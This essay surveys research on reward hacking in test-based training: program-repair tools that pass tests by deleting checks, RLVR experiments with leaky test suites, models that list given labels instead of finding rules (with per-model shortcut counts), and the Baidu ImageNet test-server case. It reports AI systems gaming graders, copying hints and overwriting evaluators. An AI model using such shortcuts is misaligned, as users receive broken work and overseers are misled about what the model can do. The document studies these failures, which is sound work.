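Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests properly, five were correct, fixing only two defects. All but six of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion or an inserted `return` or `exit`. Often a check fired wrongly in one test, and the patch removed it because no test covered a case where it should fire, as in `withdraw`. One such patch reopened a hole in libtiff that let a remote attacker run code. But GenProg's correct patches were also deletions, and they behaved the same way as the developers' fixes.

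Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had got wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added tests that exposed those patches, it produced none. GenProg had therefore still fixed only 2 of the 105 defects. One likely reason is that its search space contained few correct patches. A later tool could generate correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches.

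Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how much the elaborate search contributed. Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a branch to go one way, or inserting a `return`.

| Defects | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Originally reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 | n/a |
| With a patch that passes the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
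| With a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both measures. Its results are also evidence against the claim that a pass-or-fail signal carries too little information to matter. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates for each defect it patched, so selecting one took at most log₂(1,700) ≈ 10.7 bits. That is enough to select a harmful deletion, though far too little to encode a file of expected outputs.

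### Patches under independent tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how well automated patches pass tests that weren't used to produce them. They used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so they could guide the repair with one and evaluate it with the other. The median GenProg patch passed every test that guided it but only 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean held-out pass rate was 68.7%.

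A patch may fail a held-out test because it left an old bug in place, so the failure alone doesn't prove that the search fitted the patch to the tests guiding it. A patch that breaks something that used to work is better evidence. In one case, a student's function was supposed to return the median of three integers. Only one of the six tests guiding the repair, the input (2, 0, 1) with median 1, had a second number smaller than the first. For inputs like this, GenProg's patch made the function return the third number in nearly all cases. The patched function is right for (2, 0, 1), but it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8), where the student's original correctly returned 6.

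With a different random seed, GenProg found another patch for the same function. Smith and colleagues call it a reasonable solution, and it does return the median of any three integers. Both patches came from the same search method and the same tests, so the source of the information can't explain why only one is acceptable.

The students worked under a similar restriction, since an automatic grader reported only how many tests each submission passed. Their final programs also failed held-out tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students had read the assignment, though, so some of their failures were probably ordinary mistakes that the grader's tests missed.

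Larger programs gave similar results. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) tested four tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects. Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 46.1% of the patches passed every test in an independent suite. Of the 137 patches that were a tool's best for a given defect, 39 made the program fail more independent tests than it had before patching. Repairing with larger test suites produced very slightly better patches, while higher test coverage was associated with slightly worse ones.

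Selection alone can therefore produce a solution fitted to the tests, even when the tests stay hidden. GenProg did nothing illegitimate under the replies about visibility and authorization, since it had no access to the test code and its users supplied the tests for this purpose. Only the reply about use explains what is wrong with the patched `withdraw`. But calling that patch cheating would be odd, because the mistake lay with the people who accepted the patches and wrongly took passing the tests as proof of a repair. An agent that copies from a test file may still be at fault in a way that GenProg is not.

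### Better candidates, imperfect tests

Language models have since replaced random edits as the usual source of patches, and this changes how much harm weak tests do. Let c be the probability that a proposed patch is correct, and w the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the tests accept every correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is w / (c + w). For GenProg's properly passing patches, this share was 105 of 110, or 95%, because correct proposals were so rare. A model that proposes a correct patch half the time and a passing wrong one 2% of the time would have a share of 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%, under the same tests. (Real tests are less obliging: *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged that 1,091 of 2,265 training tasks may reject a correct patch.)

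*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often current tests accept wrong patches. A language model saw the tests and tried to write patches that passed them but changed the program's behavior. The first version of the audit reported success on 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25% of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Rajan later found that in three of the SWE-bench tasks the only passing patches matched the correct fix, which lowered the SWE-bench figure to 22.4%. The revised R2E-Gym figure is between two and four of the 16 tasks. A stronger attacker that also saw part of the correct fix succeeded on 28 of the SWE-bench tasks in one run. Without seeing any of the fix, its success rate was 32%.

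These rates describe what the tests would let through if someone tried to fool them. Wrong patches are much less common in ordinary use. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models available on another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Language models made those judgments and may have missed some errors, but even if the true number were several times higher, the rate would be far below GenProg's. Repairing the tests is also hard. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix.

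### Selecting a program or selecting a policy

GenProg and RLVR both score attempts with tests and favor the ones that pass. Repair search then gives the user the same program that the tests scored, so a bank that receives a repaired `withdraw` also receives any fault the tests missed. RLVR instead uses the scored program to update the weights of a policy, which later writes programs for other tasks. Most of those tasks have tests that were not used in training.

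This difference gives some support to the reply that models learn general methods from reward. Removing one particular check from `withdraw` doesn't help in a task about calendar dates, so training on many tasks would rarely reinforce it. GenProg has no similar incentive to find general fixes, because it starts afresh with each bug.

But a general method can still be incorrect. Kali applies the same crude strategy of deleting functionality to every program, and it passes the tests on 27 of 105 defects while fixing only three. A model that learned to find the same deletions would be rewarded on about 26% of those tasks but fix only about 3%. Training on many tasks tends to remove tricks that work on only one of them, but not a shortcut that works because many test suites have the same gap. The reply therefore also depends on the gaps varying enough between tasks that no single shortcut works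 widely. They did not vary enough in GenProg's benchmark, where the tests often exercised a feature only in the case that was broken.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of selection. They often have a model attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train another model to imitate them. In one public collection of 5,016 such attempts, Rajan confirmed that 324, or about 6.5%, were wrong fixes. Tests selected these programs, as in GenProg, but here their faults also become training examples for a policy. On the separate question of whether rewarding wrong programs makes a policy worse, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that small models mostly kept making errors they had made before training.

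## Training a model on a test suite with gaps

When a test suite accepts a wrong program, RLVR rewards that program every time a model writes it. Random grading errors tend to average out over a long training run, but a gap in the tests keeps rewarding the same mistakes. In July 2026, Zhang reported an experiment on how this affects a model. The experiment is the closest yet to a direct test of selection across episodes, because it used ordinary test suites without planted loopholes.

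The mistakes in question can be entirely honest. For example, a model might confuse the digit sum with the digital root, which comes from adding up the digits repeatedly until only one is left:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return 1 + (n - 1) % 9
```

This function passes all three earlier tests but returns 4 instead of 13 for 58. It is a false positive, even though it contains nothing taken from a test.

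### Two sets of tests for the same tasks

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model, on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short, mostly basic Python exercises. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps, with eight attempts per group. In the leaky runs, a program earned reward by passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the hardened runs, it had to pass the extra tests from a later extension called MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both kinds of run used the same five random seeds and differed only in their tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from another set of Python problems.

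The extra tests replaced the original ones, and for most tasks the two sets share no tests. A hardened run could therefore reward a program that failed an original test, but this happened in only about 1.25% of rewarded attempts.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the questions, sample sizes and decision rules before the data existed, so the results of those comparisons are confirmatory. Zhang labels anything worked out after seeing the data as exploratory, including most of the evidence about why the models behaved as they did.

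Zhang reports that the prompts were identical in both kinds of run, but not whether they contained tests. They may well have, since the usual MBPP+ prompt includes one of the original tests. MBPP descriptions often omit the name of the function to write, and Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, criticize the dataset for relying on test cases to convey the right signature. About half of all attempts in the hardened runs earned reward, which would be hard to achieve by guessing function names, so the prompts must have supplied the names somehow.

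If the prompts did include a test, the model had some within-episode access, so the experiment is not a pure case of selection. The comparison would still show the effect of changing the reward, since the visible test was the same in both kinds of run. However, that test would have been more useful to the model in the leaky runs, where it also counted toward the reward. Zhang scanned the rewarded false positives and found no signs of hacking, so the models probably did not copy from a test even if they saw one.

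### More reward, but the same skill

The leaky runs earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training than the hardened runs, but the hardened models finished 0.20 points ahead on the held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points from leaky training would be acceptable, and in this confirmatory analysis the 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. The extra reward reflected gaps in the tests, and earning it did not measurably change the models' programming ability.

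The bound is less reassuring than it looks, because the models improved little in either kind of run. They gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.7 points on the other held-out set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain.

About 15% of the rewarded attempts in the leaky runs failed the extra tests. Not all of these 2,821 programs were wrong, because the extra tests contain mistakes too. For example, one task is to find the length of the longest run of uppercase letters. MBPP+ took its expected outputs from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1. Zhang first tried to estimate the share of real errors from small samples, but those checks did not meet Zhang's accuracy requirements. Zhang then classified all 2,821 programs under written rules and found that 47.57% were genuinely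 wrong. The others failed because an extra test was mistaken, used an invalid input, checked behavior the task had not specified, or timed out on code that was correct but slow.

That figure is exploratory, and it was 68.84% before Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Even at the low end of its 95% interval (36.4% to 60.5%), the model was regularly rewarded for code with real bugs.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would have this problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Tasks with a higher share tended to have more false positives among their rewarded attempts during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. This result is confirmatory too. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst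 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

Zhang set the criteria for a successful replication, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the table, a leaky task is one where the untrained model produced at least one false positive.

| Result | Status | Qwen | deepseek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between false positives before and during training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
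| False positives among rewarded attempts, leaky tasks minus other tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Lead of hardened models on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive, but not significant |

The last row is the only evidence that the leaky reward did harm on new tasks, and it is weak. Five of the 47 leaky held-out tasks account for 60% of the gap in the Qwen runs, and the gap was reversed in the deepseek models. The Llama results on held-out MBPP tasks were too imprecise to rule out a loss of 1.5 points, so Zhang's finding of little or no harm is firmer for the other two models than for Llama.

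### Mistakes the models already made

Training might have taught the models to exploit gaps in the tests, or the models might already have been making mistakes that the tests missed. If the models had learned to exploit the gaps, false positives should have become a larger share of rewarded attempts. In the Qwen runs, this share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek.

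More direct evidence comes from new programs that Zhang sampled from the three models as they were before training, on 11 tasks where trained models kept earning reward with a characteristic wrong output. On nine of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training. Other ways of combining the models give a count of seven or ten. The trained models also did not settle on particular wrong programs. On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. These findings are exploratory, but they fit the confirmatory correlation. If training had created many new mistakes, 16 samples from an untrained model could hardly have predicted the rewarded ones so well.

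Exploitation might take more than 400 steps to develop, so Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with deepseek and Llama, using three seeds for each kind of reward. None of the 12 runs showed growth in exploitation by the criteria fixed beforehand. This negative result is meaningful for deepseek, where the test was sensitive enough, but for Llama the test would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time. The longer runs also reused the same 250 tasks, so they don't show what would happen with other test suites.

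Zhang calls this selection of existing errors, but the tests did the selecting, because they determined which mistakes earned reward. Training did not increase the share of those mistakes among the outputs that passed.

### Why the reward can't tell right from wrong

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `digit_sum`. Three are correct loops, two compute the digital root, and three crash. Under the original three tests, each of the five passing attempts gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each crash gets about −1.29. The loops and the digital-root programs get the same advantage, as the loop and the copied table did earlier, and no change to the group size or the learning rate could separate them. A fourth test on the input 58 would, because only the loops would pass it. Each loop would then get an advantage of about +1.29, while the digital-root programs and the crashes would each get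 about −0.77.

In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so the group contained no correct program. The figure was nearly 14% for the other two models. All the positive advantage in such a group goes to programs that fail the extra tests. This exploratory finding makes the lack of growth more surprising, because the updates did push the models toward some wrong programs. One plausible explanation is that a nearly correct program shares most of its text with a correct one, so rewarding it would also reinforce useful patterns, such as valid syntax and the right kind of loop.

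The problem is not specific to GRPO. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nothing recorded during training can reveal accepted errors if the only feedback comes from the verifier (the grader). They compare a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The rewards and updates depend only on what the verifier accepts, so training would produce the same record in both cases. A monitor that relied on this record would therefore raise false alarms in the first case as often as it caught errors in the second.

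However, someone who understands the task can add information that the record lacks. In another of Zhang's exploratory tests, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read programs without running them and estimated whether each was correct. Given a genuinely wrong false positive and a correct solution, it rated the wrong one less likely to be correct about 90% of the time.

### When accepted errors take over

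In other experiments, a flawed grader does make a model steadily worse. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this in a simplified version of RLVR, where the weights move smoothly in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct response, a wrong but accepted one, and a rejected one. Then q grows exactly when

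$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes the model prefer accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors have more influence on the update when they receive more of the reward.

The simplest case is a policy that chooses among three fixed responses, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In a neural network the responses share weights, which can raise or lower this threshold. Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with different starting shares of accepted errors. At 10%, correctness rose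 along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

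The model could read the hint while it worked, so this result also depends on within-episode access. But the hints were available from the beginning, and copying was one of several approaches the model used until reward training led it to copy almost every time. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

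In Zhang's Qwen runs, by contrast, only about 7% of rewarded attempts were genuinely wrong. Zhang's result is therefore compatible with the condition but can't be predicted from it, since nobody has measured the gradients for those runs.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found growth on a non-programming task. They trained models of about four billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control policies, rules that allow or block an action. They could compute exactly which features of a case had determined each decision, so they could train a model on a flawed score while tracking the true quality of its explanations.

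One flawed score rewarded a model for citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. Models trained on it padded their answers with irrelevant features. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The flawed score reached 0.940 on held-out policies, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

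Other flaws were harmless. A grader that used an outdated copy of the policy gave inaccurate scores but still ranked most explanations in the right order, and models trained on it ended with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. The effect of a flaw also depended on the model's ability. A version of Phi-3.5-mini that began with a true score of 0.672 lost almost nothing by training on the score that ignored padding. After more fine-tuning raised its starting score to 0.764, the same training left it 0.087 below a copy trained on the exact score. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The loss from the padding reward was 0.218 in the original setup but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs of a second implementation, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

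*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a starker failure, but without training a language model. Ray wrote graders with deliberate bugs and had simple learning methods choose among prepared answers, some of which exploited the bugs. With a buggy math grader, one method reached an average reward of 0.97 with about 17% of its answers correct. With a strict grader, reward and correctness were both about 0.91. This shows that optimization will favor an exploit once it is available. It provides little evidence of how often a model would come up with one, because Ray supplied the exploits.

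### Narrow mistakes and broad tricks

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether a model can find and reproduce the errors. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues made a grader for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. But models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave them too little advantage.

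Gupta and Joshi classify the gaps in Zhang's tests as errors that a model can't exploit. Their classification partly restates Zhang's result. The models did find mistakes that earned reward, and they kept making them on the same tasks throughout training. They seem to have lacked a single trick that worked on many tasks, as deleting functionality did for the repair tool Kali. A model that earns reward by copying a hint, padding an explanation or writing "python" can do the same on the next task, so each success makes the trick more likely on other tasks too.

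The studies probably differ mainly in the breadth of the trick, but they differ in other ways too. Errors made up a much larger share of accepted responses at the start in the digit-replacement experiment than in Zhang's. Zhang's models could also earn plenty of reward honestly, since about half of their attempts in the leaky runs passed both the original and extra tests. Wu and Tang, by contrast, saw models return to overwriting their evaluator when honest solutions earned too little. None of these studies settles how much breadth matters, because none varied it while holding everything else fixed.

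Zhang's experiment gives qualified support to the reply that reward instills general methods and not particular answers. Wrong programs earned reward for hundreds of steps without measurably affecting the average held-out score, which is what we would expect on that view if each mistake helps on only one task. The experiment also bears on the argument that everything a trained model writes is tainted because different tests would have produced different weights. Zhang did train with different tests, and the pass rate on new tasks changed by about 0.2 points. The weights do depend on the tests, but here that made very little difference to what the models could do, although their programs might still have differed in ways that a pass rate doesn't capture.

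The result is much weaker evidence that reward replaces bad habits with good general ones, because the models improved by only two or three points and kept making the rewarded mistakes. When reward did change a model's habits dramatically, as with the copied hints, the model learned a completely general habit that was wrong.

Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on exercises a few lines long, so the result may not hold for larger models. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes for a weak test suite to reward. It might also learn which cases test suites tend to omit, such as empty inputs, and stop handling them in any of its code. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Phi-3.5-mini exploited the padding reward only after it had improved at the task.

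## Listing the given answers instead of finding the rule

Some tasks deliberately give a model the expected answers. In an induction task, the prompt contains labeled examples, and the model has to find a general rule that explains the labels. A model that only copies the labels has not found a rule, but it has used only information it was meant to see. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models copy the labels and tested whether RLVR can teach them to do so.

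Their tasks came from SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles that Helff, Omar and colleagues introduced in *SLR* (2025). Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one. According to the prompt, a train's direction depends on its composition, and the rule should be as short as possible.

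### Renaming the trains

A small puzzle with four trains appears in test code that Helff published under the username lukashelff. Two trains, train0 and train2, each have a red car and go east. The other two, train1 and train3, each have a blue car and go west. One correct answer is this line of Prolog, a logic programming language:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

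The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". Capital letters stand for any object, so a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The shortcut simply names the eastbound trains:

```prolog
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).
```

Both answers label all four trains correctly. A grader that checks only the labels, which Helff and colleagues call an extensional verifier, accepts both. Isomorphic perturbation testing separates them as follows:

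1. The model answers the original puzzle once.
2. The tester runs the answer on that puzzle and checks the labels.
3. The tester gives every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1, for example. Colors, lengths and other attributes stay the same.
4. The tester runs the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed puzzle.
5. If the answer passes the first check and fails the second, it counts as a shortcut.

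The red-car rule still works because t1 still has a red car, but the list now labels nothing eastbound because no train is called train0 any more. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

The provenance criterion doesn't distinguish the list from the rule. The list satisfies it because every label in the list came from the task. Those labels could also count as tests, since the extensional verifier checks them, but then the rule would fail the criterion too, because an honest model infers it from the same labels.

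The list breaks an instruction, because the prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`. However, GPT-5 sometimes wrote lists in that form. In one answer, a train was eastbound if it had car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues find this version more worrying because it looks like a real rule.

Researchers in inductive logic programming, the field that studies such puzzles, typically prefer short programs. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) explains that this is partly to avoid storing every positive example, which it describes as a trivial and useless solution. Preferring short programs doesn't rule out lists in the easiest SLR-Bench puzzles, which have one train of each kind, because the list is then a single fact and is shorter than any real rule.

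### Which models made lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. These are the shortcut counts for some of the models they classed as trained with RLVR:

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
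| GPT-5 Mini, high | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that they classed as having no RLVR produced no shortcuts at all.

Models took this shortcut much more often on harder puzzles, partly because they found the real rule less often. GPT-5 Nano took it on 15% of easy puzzles and 74% of hard ones. Among the puzzles it failed to solve with a real rule, the increase was much smaller, from about 57% to 76%.

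GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts when given more computing time to reason, and Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding them. The extra computation also helped the model find rules, since the share of hard puzzles it really solved rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort. Some other models took fewer shortcuts at high effort than at medium. On AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which Helff's research group maintains, GPT-5 Nano's shortcut total rose from 70 at low effort to 368 at medium, then fell to 325 at high. The totals for the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B were 4, 57 and 11.

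### Does RLVR cause it?

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, but their results are less clear-cut. They tested two sizes of OLMo-3, both trained with RLVR, and neither listed the given answers. They also had to presume which of OpenAI's models had been trained with RLVR.

The classification of Ministral 3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, is also doubtful. Helff and colleagues present the models as reasoning models trained without RLVR. But Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes training the Reasoning versions with GRPO on math and code problems, while the Instruct versions did not go through this stage. Helff and colleagues don't specify which versions they tested. If they used the Reasoning versions, the Ministral results count against their conclusion.

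The leaderboard results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that RLVR is enough to cause listing. Of the 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort, only 14 produced more than three shortcuts, and 13 of those use OpenAI models. Gemini 3 Flash produced none while solving almost as many puzzles as GPT-5. If RLVR were enough, the behavior should be spread more evenly across developers' reasoning models. Some of OpenAI's training tasks may have had graders that accepted lists, which would better explain the pattern, but that is a guess outsiders can't check. The group's later page on its testing tool, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, attributes the behavior only to "some LLMs".

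Lists can also come from confusion. In their 2025 error analysis, Helff and colleagues found that very small models such as Llama-3.2-1B named particular trains or cars where a rule needs variables, which they interpreted as a failure to understand abstraction. None of the answers that named particular trains solved a puzzle. GPT-5 Nano's lists, however, had every label right, so confusion is a less plausible explanation for them.

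A training experiment provides better evidence for a causal link. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. One copy received rewards from the extensional verifier, and the other from the isomorphic verifier, which rejects lists. Everything else was the same. Throughout training, they scored both copies' answers with both verifiers. The maximum reward was 10.

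In the copy trained on the extensional verifier, the extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the isomorphic score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

Both copies went through RLVR, but only the one whose grader accepted lists learned to rely on them, so the grader made the difference. This is a narrower claim than the comparison between models seemed to support. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run for each grader. The experiment also does not show where GPT-5 Nano's habit came from, since it used a different model and trained it directly on the puzzles.

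*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) places this result and Zhang's in rival accounts, one in which RLVR amplifies hacking and one in which models inherit it from earlier training. Each account could be right about a different kind of error. Listing works on every train puzzle because every prompt supplies its own labels, whereas the mistakes in Zhang's runs were narrow.

### A format that only the test reveals

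Information taken directly from a test can also be harmless. Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a date-selection widget that crashed when a user's request contained an enormous year. The bug report didn't specify what the widget should return instead, but the test requires the exact string "0-0-0". As Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a developer could reasonably return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, and fail the test.

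Suppose a colleague has already written that test, and a developer reads it to find out what the widget should return. The developer then writes code that returns "0-0-0" whenever any part of a date is too large to process. Few reviewers would object that the string came from the test rather than the task, because the code handles every oversized date. If the code returned the same string only for the year in the test, it would be a hack.

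Limiting the provenance criterion to hardcoded answers would exempt the general fix, but the criterion would then separate programs by how general they are rather than by where their information came from. The limit also fails for the *EVILGENIE* problem whose tests accept only one arbitrary pair when N is 1, since a program can hardcode that pair and still be correct on every input.

Such details are common in real test suites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail before any test of their behavior runs. OpenAI found tests that enforce specific implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited, though it had picked those tasks because its o3 model often failed them. Aggarwal and Hu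 had two language models judge whole benchmarks, and both judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as requiring something the description leaves open.

An agent that read these hidden tests during an evaluation would spoil the measurement, but that objection depends on the agent being evaluated. The same code would be fine from a developer with permission to read the tests.

An answer can therefore be illegitimate without coming from a test, like the list of trains, or legitimate even though it came from one, like the Django fix.

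### Changing what doesn't matter

Isomorphic perturbation testing suggests a rival criterion, invariance, under which a solution is legitimate if it still works when incidental details of the tests change. This is a more precise form of the reply that how a model uses information is what matters. The list of trains fails because the trains' names are incidental. The general Django fix passes because it works for any other oversized year, while the version written for a single year fails. The table for `digit_sum` fails when the inputs change, which is also how held-out tests can expose it.

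Invariance also helps address the argument that every solution from a trained model is tainted. Under this criterion, the tests' influence on the weights is a problem only if the model's solutions depend on incidental details of the tests. However, the criterion applies to solutions, not conduct, so Qwen3-4B's correct programs would satisfy it even when the model had also overwritten its evaluator.

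The main difficulty with invariance is that someone has to decide which details are incidental. The train puzzles look easy in this respect, because the prompt makes direction depend on a train's composition and not its name. But Helff's test code includes another shortcut:

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- \+ westbound(T).
```

This rule classifies a train as eastbound if the train is not westbound. It contains no names, so it would still work after any renaming that left the westbound labels in place. The isomorphic check catches it only because the check also removes those labels, after which every train counts as eastbound. Helff and colleagues had to decide that a real rule should not use the labels, as well as the names.

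Another kind of list would probably pass both checks. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, by the color and length of all its cars, and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, the answer would pass without capturing a general pattern. The shortcut counts are therefore best read as minimums.

In the Django case, people could reasonably disagree about which details are incidental. The developer's fix would still pass if the test used a different oversized year, but it would fail if the test expected a different string. Aggarwal and Hu treat the string as an arbitrary choice that a fair test shouldn't enforce, but a maintainer whose other code relied on "0-0-0" would treat it as a requirement.

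Tests can reject correct patches or accept incomplete ones. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests in flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. Of these, 61% passed, so many may have been correct all along. But when the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed patches also passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported bug but missed a closely related case that the loosened tests no longer checked.

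Written instructions reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. Aggarwal and Hu gave both judges the same detailed definition, and on SWE-bench Verified their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 11% of the tasks, their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale. More complete task descriptions should help, since a detail the description requires is no longer incidental. But *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, even though the prompts had been written from scratch and reviewed. SWE-bench Pro gives agents extra lists of requirements and interfaces, and both judges still flagged 35% of its public tasks.

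## The ImageNet test server: when scores alone broke the rules

In 2015 a research team from the Chinese internet company Baidu got into serious trouble over a test whose answers it had never seen. The team was competing in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The organizers kept the correct labels for the test images secret. A team could upload its program's predictions to a test server and get back a score, but the upload page carried the warning "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

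### What the organizers objected to

On May 19, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around this limit by creating several accounts. In a second notice on June 2, ImageNet (2015) named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. One account that kept to the limit could have made about 48 submissions in that period. The organizers asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for the next 12 months.

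They gave two reasons why the extra scores mattered. A team that tests many slightly different programs can pick whichever happens to score best and so gain "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the scores to decide what to work on next, although only the training and validation data should guide that decision.

In a message that the organizers published with their second notice, Ren Wu, who led the team, apologized for exceeding the limit. Wu later denied breaking any rule. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, Wu argues that "you" on the upload page meant one person. The team's paper had five authors, so under that reading they could have made around 260 submissions in six months, and their only mistake was to exceed ten submissions in two of those weeks. That reading doesn't explain why five authors needed 30 accounts. Baidu held its own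 inquiry, concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and dismissed Wu.

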